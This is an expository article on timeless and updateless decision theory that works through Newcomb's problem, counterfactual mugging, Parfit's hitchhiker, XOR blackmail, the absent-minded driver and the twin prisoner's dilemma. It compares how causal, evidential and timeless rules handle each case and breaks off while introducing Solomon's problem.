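# Timeless and updateless decision theory as formal models of agents

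## Agents, environments and the two standard decision rules

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two proposals about how an agent should choose when other parts of its world can predict, copy or reason about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed TDT. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation that produces its decision. Wei Dai proposed UDT. In its developed form, a UDT agent picks a plan that gives a response to every possible observation, using the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

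Timeless and updateless decision theory were responses to two older rules. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act with the highest expected utility given that it performs that act. In most situations the two rules select the same act. They can select different acts when the environment contains a predictor, meaning a part whose behaviour depends on what the agent does or would do.

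### Utility, histories and policies

A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome an act will bring, it calculates the act's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the products.

The probabilities of the outcomes have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as fixed. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, compared with 0.4 × 100 = 40 for not studying.

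Many problems run over several steps, and at each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. Its observation history h is the string of observations it has received so far. A policy π is a function that assigns an action π(h) to every possible history, including those that never occur. If an agent will see either a red or a green light and can then press a button or leave it alone, it has two actions but four policies: always press, never press, press only on red, and press only on green.

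The agent's prior is the probability distribution it holds before its first observation. Let z stand for a complete history, one that runs to the end of the problem. The expected utility of a policy under the prior is

EU(π) = Σ_z P(z | π) · U(z)

where P(z | π) is the prior probability that following π from the start leads to z. An agent that is unsure what kind of world it faces averages P(z | π) over the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability.

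### Ordinary and policy-dependent environments

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation. In an ordinary environment, that probability depends only on the history so far and the actions the agent has taken. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this kind of model dualistic, because the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. They consider the assumption accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It does not hold for an agent whose surroundings contain other agents running the same source code, or somebody who has read that code.

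A policy-dependent environment, written e(π, h), takes the whole policy as an input. For example, a bank that can accurately judge character might lend only to people who would repay. It turns an applicant away because of what he would have done when repayment was due, and since he never gets the loan, no record of his actual conduct includes that choice.

An ordinary environment is a policy-dependent environment in which e(π, h) = e(π′, h) whenever π and π′ choose the same actions at every point up to and including h. The next observation therefore doesn't depend on what the policy would do in other histories or later on. In both kinds of environment, P(z | π) is the product of the probabilities of the successive observations along z.

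### Conditioning and intervening

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the standard rules as variants of a single formula. In the notation used here, the expected utility of an action a after history h is

EU(a) = Σ_o P(a ↪ o; h) · U(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes and P(a ↪ o; h) is the probability that o would come about in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. Theorists disagree about how to construct the hypothetical case. EDT and CDT construct it as follows:

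EDT(h) = argmax_a E[U | h, a]

CDT(h) = argmax_a E[U | h, do(a)]

Here E stands for expectation, and argmax_a picks the action that makes the expression after it largest.

An agent using EDT evaluates an act a by conditioning on it, which means discarding every possibility in which it does not do a and rescaling the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Whatever tends to accompany a therefore counts in the evaluation, whether or not a causes it. An agent using CDT evaluates a by intervening, which means imagining that the act is set directly to a, letting the effects of the act follow, and leaving everything else as it was.

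Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a nearby stranger buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 in her actual situation, she would be $99 worse off.

To make the difference exact, Everitt and colleagues add a hidden state s, something the agent cannot see that may influence both its action and the outcome. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, then splits the joint probability into factors:

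P(s, a, o) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(o | s, a)

The operation do(a), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, deletes the middle factor, the one that describes how the hidden state influences the action. An act that the agent sets by hand has no other causes, and so it carries no news about them. The two rules therefore use these probabilities:

EDT: P(o | a) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s)

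The two rules differ only in the last term, which is P(s | a) for EDT and P(s) for CDT. This means only an EDT agent revises its beliefs about the hidden state based on the act it is considering. The rules agree when the act carries no information about the hidden state, because P(s | a) then equals P(s).

Philosophers have formulated CDT in other ways. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of statements of the form "if I did a, then o would happen". Brian Skyrms averaged over everything the agent cannot influence, which amounts to the CDT line above, and David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions give the same recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions.

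### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Its forecast is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes.

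| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is evidence of a full box and two-boxing is evidence of an empty one:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000p

EU(both boxes) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

The first quantity is larger when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At p = 0.99, the two values are $990,000 and $11,000.

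A CDT agent reasons that the box is already full or already empty. Let q be its probability that the box is full. Intervening on the act leaves q alone:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every q. The accuracy p does not appear in the calculation, so a CDT agent takes both boxes at every p, even against a predictor that never errs.

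The claim that EDT recommends one-boxing needs two qualifications. First, the agent must give each of its acts a nonzero probability, because it cannot condition on an event of probability zero. An EDT agent already certain that it will take both boxes cannot calculate a value for one-boxing, so it takes both. Second, Ellery Eells argued that an EDT agent that fully knows its own beliefs and desires also takes both boxes. On his view, those beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the forecast. An agent that already knows them learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice, so it has no evidential reason to take only one box.

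CDT's answer also depends on a modelling choice, which is to treat the contents of the box as part of the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues point out that a modeller can always fold the hidden state into the randomness of the outcome without changing the probability of any action or observation. In Newcomb's problem, this gives a model in which one-boxing yields a million with probability p, and a CDT agent using that model takes one box. An EDT agent makes the same choice under either model. CDT therefore needs a correct account of what causes what, which the observable probabilities do not supply.

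Which choice is rational remains in dispute. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of the responding philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The main case for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, although the act itself remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to an agent's decision, not to how the agent reaches it, so any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million. This seems a good reply to the charge that the problem rewards irrationality, but it does not address the causal argument, which concerns what to do once the box is sealed.

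EDT does worse than CDT in the toxoplasmosis problem, a modern form of an older puzzle about smoking. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill, and an agent who may be infected must decide whether to pet a kitten. In the version that Everitt and colleagues calculate, petting is worth 1, illness is worth −10, half of all agents carry the parasite, and 80% of carriers pet the kitten, compared with 20% of non-carriers. An EDT agent treats petting as evidence of infection, so it calculates an expected utility of −7 for petting and −2 for abstaining, and it abstains. A CDT agent calculates −4 for petting and −5 for abstaining, so it pets the kitten. Petting cannot cause infection, so the EDT agent gives up a pleasure without improving its health. To do well in both this problem and Newcomb's, an agent would have to pet the kitten and one-box, but neither formula recommends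 both.

Everitt and colleagues also extend Newcomb's problem over two steps, where agents following either rule run into trouble with their own future choices. In one variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. An EDT agent takes one box without the contract, but a CDT agent signs if it can do so before the forecast. With the contract in force, the CDT agent will prefer one box, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will clear $700,000. Without the contract, and with an even chance of a full box, it expects $501,000.

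In another variant, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent declines, although looking is free, because it would take both boxes after looking. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever it saw. At p = 0.99, the plan of looking and then one-boxing has an expected utility of $990,000 when judged at the start, the same as one-boxing without looking. But the agent would abandon that plan as soon as it looked, so the plan lacks dynamic consistency, the property that an agent later wants to carry out what it earlier judged best.

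Policy-dependence becomes unavoidable when the agent can see inside the box before acting. The probability of observing a full box then depends on what the agent would do after observing one, and only an environment of the form e(π, h) can express that. In the original problem, the agent learns the contents only after it acts, so an ordinary environment can reproduce the payoffs by making them depend on the act.

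### A short chronology

The first write-ups of the newer theories appeared on the web forum LessWrong, forty years after Nozick's paper. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a problem there called counterfactual mugging, which became a standard test for updateless rules. On 13 August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) combined ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own to form the rule now known as UDT1, partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. Yudkowsky responded within a week with a summary of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which credited Nesov and Dai with possibly solving one of TDT's open problems. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's revision, UDT1.1, to February 2010 and Yudkowsky's full paper on TDT to the same year. In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea behind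 TDT as functional decision theory (FDT).

Philosophers independently developed similar ideas. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, Gary Drescher defended one-boxing in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

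## Problems that reward a policy rather than a single action

An agent that looks inside Newcomb's opaque box and then takes both boxes abandons the plan it rated highest before looking. Similar conflicts arise in counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and the absent-minded driver. In each, the agent can calculate the best policy in advance, but at least one common way of reasoning at the moment of choice leads it to depart from that policy.

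### Dynamic consistency

Write π* for the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. A dynamically consistent agent still prefers the action π*(h) when it reaches a history h. To see how an agent could come to prefer something else, split the expected utility of a policy according to whether h occurs:

EU(π) = P(h | π) · E[U | h, π] + P(not h | π) · E[U | not h, π]

An agent that has updated on h assigns h probability one, so it compares its options by E[U | h, π] alone. In an ordinary environment, the choice of π(h) affects only that term, so an option that is best after h is also best in advance.

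In a policy-dependent environment, the choice of π(h) can change other terms in the formula. It changes P(h | π) if something in the agent's past acted on a forecast of π(h). It changes E[U | not h, π] if something acts on that forecast in a branch where h does not occur. The formula also assumes that the agent encounters h at most once, but an agent with a faulty memory may encounter it twice and make the same choice both times.

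### A branch the agent is not in: counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, an honest predictor tosses a fair coin and explains its terms only after the coin has landed. If the coin falls one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it falls the other way, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicted that the agent would have paid if asked. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) excludes the usual reasons for paying. The offer will never recur, and the agent heard of it too late to sign a contract. The coin is deterministic, so almost no parallel world contains a copy of the agent who collects the prize.

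Dai wrote the problem as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent starts with $100, the demand comes on heads and the prize on tails, and utility equals the final balance. With a perfect predictor, the two policies have these values:

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

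Suppose the coin has come up heads. A CDT agent would have $0 after paying and $100 after refusing, so it refuses. An EDT agent also refuses. Its willingness to pay would be good evidence about what the predictor does on tails, but the agent has already ruled out tails. Both agents therefore follow the policy worth $100.

Paying is the better policy only if the predictor is accurate enough. Let p be the probability that its forecast is right, whichever policy the agent has:

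EU(pay) = ½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

EU(refuse) = ½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000(1 − p)) = 5,100 − 5,000p

Paying is worth more when 10,000p > 5,050, or p > 0.505. At p = 0.9, paying is worth $4,550 and refusing is worth $600. In Dai's program, the predictor is a separate function that the agent has to examine to estimate its accuracy.

The calculation also depends on the agent's prior over which predictors it will meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined an opposite predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original demand. If the agent meets this second predictor with probability q and the original one otherwise, the policy of paying gains $4,950(1 − q) on average, and the policy of refusing gains $10,000q. Paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. This does not undermine the advance calculation, but an agent that has never heard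 of either predictor needs some reason to think the original more likely.

A further assumption is that the agent knows it is facing the real demand. A predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent would also see heads and hear the demand. If the agent is the simulated one, paying would cause the real agent to receive $10,000 on tails. A CDT agent will therefore pay if it thinks it is likely enough to be the simulated one and cares about the real agent's balance.

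### The agent's past: Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and pay her. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

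Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it because, given that it has already arrived, paying would only leave it $1,000 poorer. If the agents can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind.

To value the policies in advance, set survival without payment at zero and assume that the driver judges honest and dishonest agents equally well:

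EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Paying makes the agent worse off once it is in the city, but if predictions are 99% accurate, a policy of paying raises the probability of getting there from 0.01 to 0.99. The policy remains better than refusing to pay for any accuracy above about 0.50025.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor fills the large box only if it forecasts that the agent, seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because the threat of death is vivid or because cheating a rescuer feels wrong. Anyone who wants to treat the two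 cases differently therefore needs a relevant reason other than the payoffs.

XOR blackmail shows that handing over money is not always the policy with the highest advance value. The problem comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein and is named after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000. A predictor knows whether the house has termites and perfectly forecasts whether the agent would pay. It sends the agent a letter demanding $100 if and only if either the house has termites or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

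| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter arrives, agent loses $100 | No letter, agent loses $10,000 | −$199 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter, agent loses nothing | Letter arrives, agent loses $10,000 | −$100 |

An EDT agent holding the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites and it loses $100, and if it refuses, the house has termites and it loses $10,000. But paying has no effect on the termites, and because the agent is disposed to pay, it receives the letter 99% of the time instead of 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eells's defence of EDT does not change this result, since an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays.

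A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying costs $100 and does not change the probability of termites, whatever the agent takes that to be after reading the letter. Refusing is the better policy, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT agent reaches it through a strange hypothetical. Suppose the house has termites and somebody asks the agent what would have happened if it had paid. The agent answers that the letter would still have come and the house would still have been infested. That would mean the predictor was wrong, although the agent believes the predictor never errs.

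The predictor's accuracy does not affect which policy is better here. The expected damage from termites is $100 under either policy, and an agent that pays loses its payments as well. Accuracy does matter in another blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she expects the agent to pay. CDT and EDT agents both pay once the program is running, so she can safely target them. Suppose she always recognises agents who would pay, but with probability ε mistakes an agent who would refuse for one who would pay. Paying then costs $1,000, and refusing costs $1,000,000ε on average. Refusing is the better policy only when ε is below 0.001.

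### Another instance of the agent: the absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver problem, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), involves no predictor. A driver sitting in a bar plans his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit takes him home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same to him, and on reaching one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

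His observation is the same at both intersections, so a policy must prescribe the same behaviour at both. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability c at each intersection, his expected payoff is

V(c) = (1 − c) · 0 + c(1 − c) · 4 + c² · 1 = 4c − 3c²

This is largest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In an ordinary decision tree, randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may meet the same information twice along one path. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to a 1957 paper by J. R. Isbell.

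The apparent paradox arises when the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Let α be his probability that it is the first one. If he then adopts a new value of c, he might calculate his expected payoff as

α(4c − 3c²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3c)

The first bracket is the value of continuing the trip from the first intersection, and the second is the value from the second intersection. The expression is largest at c = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at c = 0 if that is negative. Under the original plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, which suggests α = 0.6. The best choice then appears to be c = 1/3, with an apparent payoff of 1.8 compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection would earn only V(1/3) = 1 on average.

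If the driver cannot randomise, his reasoning goes in a circle. His best plan is to continue at both intersections, so when he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems worth 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But if he is a driver who exits, he would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first one and he should continue.

The driver has the same preferences in the bar and on the road, and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that this distinguishes his case from ordinary time inconsistency, in which the agent's preferences change or it learns something about the world.

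Holding α at 0.6 while changing c is part of the trouble, because α depends on c. In the discussion of Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a commenter corrected this by setting α = 1/(1 + c), the share of first intersections among all those the driver meets. The expected payoff becomes (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c), which is largest at about c = 0.53. This is still not 2/3, because every trip that earns anything passes through both intersections, and the formula counts its payoff once at each. The formula equals 2V(c)/(1 + c), which is twice the plan's expected payoff divided by the average number of intersections on a trip. Dividing by that number favours plans with fewer intersections, although the driver has no reason to want fewer.

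Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations differ between the bar and the road, but they deny that there is any paradox. At an intersection, the driver controls only what he does there. Suppose he takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given, continuing there with probability 2/3, and keeps α at 0.6. If this is the first intersection, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and if it is the second, continuing is worth 1:

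Continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also find that an optimal strategy is dynamically consistent if one treats the decision maker as a collection of separate selves.

*The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) instead traces the paradox to how the driver assigns his beliefs. The value α = 0.6 comes from counting intersections, which corresponds to the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person may wake once or twice without remembering the earlier waking. A "halfer" keeps his earlier probability for each complete trip, since he was certain to reach an intersection. The expected payoff of each plan is then still V(c), and 2/3 remains best.

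Milano and Perea report that most papers find that the plan that was optimal in advance is no longer optimal once the driver has updated. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* argues instead that the driver's evaluations shift but any danger of inconsistency is only apparent.

Dai used the absent-minded driver problem to argue for updateless reasoning. He asked why the driver should not simply remember or recompute the plan that was best at the start and follow it. Aumann and colleagues' method is more complicated, and in some problems several choices satisfy it even though only one is the best plan. If the driver cannot randomise, no choice satisfies it, because a driver who always continues would rather exit and a driver who always exits would rather continue. In Dai's solution, the agent receives a random string as part of its input and exits on one third of the possible strings, without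 ever calculating the probability that it is at the first intersection.

One participant in the discussion under *The Absent-Minded Driver* found this unsatisfying as an account of belief, since that probability seems relevant. Another replied that the driver cannot use it to decide, because its value depends on how he decides. This reply counts against the calculation that recommends c = 1/3, but it leaves open what the driver should believe about his location. The case supports choosing policies more clearly than counterfactual mugging does, because the driver at the intersection wants exactly what he wanted in the bar, whereas an agent that pays the mugger ends up poorer in the branch it is in.

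### Where each rule abandons the plan

The table sorts the problems by what depends on the agent's choice besides its ordinary effects. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that only imperfect memory links the driver's two choices. The entries for CDT and EDT apply to a driver who forms his beliefs by counting intersections. A CDT driver holds his behaviour at the other intersection fixed, while an EDT driver treats his current choice as evidence about his other choice and about where he is.

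| Problem | What else depends on the choice | Best policy | CDT agent when choosing | EDT agent when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | A branch the agent is not in | Pay | Refuses | Refuses |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The agent's past | Pay | Refuses | Refuses |
| XOR blackmail | The agent's past | Refuse | Refuses | Pays |
| Absent-minded driver | Another instance of the agent | Continue with probability 2/3 | Has no reason to depart from 2/3 | Prefers about 0.53 |

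An EDT agent is therefore dynamically inconsistent in all four problems, given these beliefs about the driver's location. In XOR blackmail, it would spend up to $99 before any letter arrives to bind itself to refuse, because at that point refusing has an expected value of −$100 and paying has an expected value of −$199. But it pays once it receives the letter.

For a CDT agent, the conflict depends on when it makes the plan. If it can commit before the forecast, it will bind itself to pay in both counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, as with the contract in Newcomb's problem. If the mugger has already made its forecast but has not yet tossed the coin, a CDT agent expects to lose $50 on average by committing, so it declines. An EDT agent would still commit, because the commitment is evidence that the forecast was favourable.

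Yudkowsky and Soares point out the same pattern in how a CDT agent would redesign itself. Given the chance, it would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence against CDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this behaviour and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

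## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent compares acts while holding the predictor's forecast fixed. Like CDT, timeless decision theory (TDT) evaluates options by intervening on a causal graph, but it sets the output of an abstract computation and treats the agent's physical act as one effect of that computation. If the predictor made its forecast by running the same computation, the forecast changes along with the act.

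### A node for an unknown result

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) begins the case for putting computations into a causal graph with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment. An observer has inspected both machines down to the transistors but has not worked out the product. She knows only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each answer a probability of one half.

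An ordinary causal graph misdescribes the observer's beliefs. Causal graphs obey the Markov condition, which implies that if neither of two events causes the other, they are independent once all their common causes are known. The observer already knows every relevant physical cause, so the graph would assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the machine in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. She considers this nearly impossible, because both machines compute the same product.

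Yudkowsky restores the Markov condition by adding a node R for the product itself. Let M and N be the numbers on the two screens, and let K be the physical state of the calculators. Then

P(M, N | K) = Σ_r P(R = r) · P(M | r, K) · P(N | r, K)

The screens are now independent given R and K, but they remain correlated while R is unknown. Nobody can observe R directly. The observer learns it by looking at one of the screens or by multiplying on paper, another physical process that she trusts to match R.

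The probabilities for R express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about a computation combines with other uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about a cause. He does not claim that the number 669,186 physically causes a screen to light up. He leaves open how to assign the prior probabilities and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being.

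A computation in this sense includes its inputs, so 678 × 987 is a computation with exactly one output, while multiplication is an algorithm that can give many. An agent's decision computation consists of its decision procedure and the beliefs and preferences that the procedure takes as inputs.

### The procedure

An agent that is still deliberating does not know the output of its own decision computation, so it can give that output a node too. The full procedure has five steps:

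1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, including the physical causes that made the agent what it is.
2. Add nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, with arrows to the physical processes that carry them out or predict them. One of these nodes, C, stands for the output of the agent's own decision computation.
3. Condition on what the agent knows, including the starting state of its decision computation.
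4. For each action a, set C to a, cut any arrows that lead into C, and recalculate everything downstream of C.
5. Calculate the expected utility of each action and output the best one.

If k stands for what the agent knows, the rule is

TDT = argmax_a Σ_o P(o | k, do(C = a)) · U(o)

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives nearly the same formula and adds that the computation must contain a reference to itself, which a technique from mathematical logic makes possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this self-reference is harmless because an agent can have a variable for its own output without knowing the variable's value.

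Step 3 prevents the agent from treating its choice as evidence about what shaped the agent. If the agent already knows its own code and desires, it learns nothing more about their origins from its decision.

Step 4 sets the output without drawing inferences from it. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) explains why, using the example of an agent whose numbered actions are each worth their number. Suppose the agent has valued action 7 at 7 and now considers action 6. If it treated choosing action 6 as evidence, it would conclude that action 6 is worth at least 7, because it knows that it always picks the best option. Cutting the arrows into C blocks this inference from a choice back to the reasons for it.

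Yudkowsky applies the procedure to Newcomb's problem using a program called Andy. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., run the copy, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The node C has arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's, so setting C to one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and setting it to two-boxing gives $1,000. If the predictor is right only with probability p, a TDT agent calculates the same two expected utilities as an EDT agent, so it takes one box under the same condition.

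One might object that this graph assumes the answer it was supposed to justify. Yudkowsky replies that an observer can inspect both Andy and his copy without knowing what they will choose, yet still expect their choices to match. Under the Markov condition, the choices must then have another common parent. This is a good argument for including C in a graph of the observer's beliefs, but it does not show that an agent should choose by intervening on C. Yudkowsky himself says that one can use his diagrams without adopting his decision procedure.

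He defends the intervention by arguing that the alternative hypotheticals are defective. When a CDT agent imagines one-boxing while the forecast stays the same, it imagines one computation giving two different outputs, and it can notice the contradiction. Its hypotheticals can also mislead it about the result of the act it actually performs. Suppose the opaque box was full on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and a CDT agent takes 0.63 as the probability that it is full now, whatever the agent does. If offered the chance to take both boxes and place a $100 side bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full, the agent expects to gain 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 from the bet, but against a reliable predictor it will almost always lose its $100.

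A CDT agent that foresees its own two-boxing would decline the bet, so the example counts only against an agent that fails to foresee its choice. A defender of CDT can also propose testing the hypotheticals by having some force that the predictor had not anticipated press the "one box" button for a habitual two-boxer. The box would then indeed be empty. Yudkowsky accepts that observation cannot settle the dispute, because the theories disagree only about acts that the agent does not perform.

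### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The same structure appears without any predictor when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical deterministic programs that must each cooperate or defect, once and without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical to it, and each cares only about its own payoff:

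| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In the causal graph, the agent's act A and the opponent's act O each have an arrow to the utility U, but no arrow connects A and O. A CDT agent therefore assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2p and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its copy also defects, so each receives 1.

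The TDT graph adds a node C with arrows to both A and O. Setting C to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting C to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the TDT agent cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein describe this reasoning as updateless, but TDT and an updateless rule use the same graph here because the programs observe nothing before they act.

The opponent does not have to be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein also describe one that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a further node X, a source of randomness with an arrow to O. If the opponent matches the agent with probability m, the values are

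EU(cooperate) = 2m

EU(defect) = m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m

Cooperation is better when m is above 0.75. At m = 0.8, it is worth 1.6 and defection is worth 1.4.

The dilemma also shows why an agent has to intervene on an abstract output. The September 2009 LessWrong post *Decision theory* compares three places to intervene: the agent's act, the physical circuitry that produces it, and the output of the algorithm the circuitry runs. An agent that intervenes on its circuitry takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has scanned that circuitry, because the scan makes the forecast a physical effect of the circuitry. But one player's circuitry has no effect on a distant copy that never examined it, so of the three kinds of agent, only the one that intervenes on the algorithm's output cooperates with such a copy.

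An agent that cooperates with its copies can be exploited by other agents. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a commenter imagined submitting a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma alongside two TDT programs. The TDT programs have access to the submitted code, but each is equally likely to face that program or the other TDT program. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If the submitted program uses CDT, a TDT program calculates an expected payoff of 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program then gets 6 against it, whereas a submitted TDT program would have received 5.

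Yudkowsky had claimed that a TDT agent would have no reason to replace its own decision rule. He answered that the claim covers only problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides, not on the algorithm it uses to decide. In the tournament, the other programs react to the submitted algorithm, so the claim does not apply there. He also wondered whether the TDT programs should defect against anybody who submits a CDT program, but he thought the question of who moves first in such a standoff was unsolved.

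### Solomon's problem

An EDT agent also cooperates with its copy, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates. Solomon's problem separates the two theories. It takes its name from a story about King Solomon in a 1978 paper by Gibbard and Harper, and it has the same structure as the toxoplasmosis problem. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses:

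| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the death rate both for people with the gene and for people without it. But if every carrier chews and nobody else does, 89% of chewers die, compared with 11% of abstainers. An EDT agent that judges its options by these two rates will abstain.

Yudkowsky asks how such a population could arise. If everybody used CDT, they would all start chewing as soon as the table appeared, and chewing would no longer indicate the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene run an evidential computation E, whose output is to abstain, while carriers run a different computation X, whose output is to chew. A man named Louie does not know which group he belongs to.

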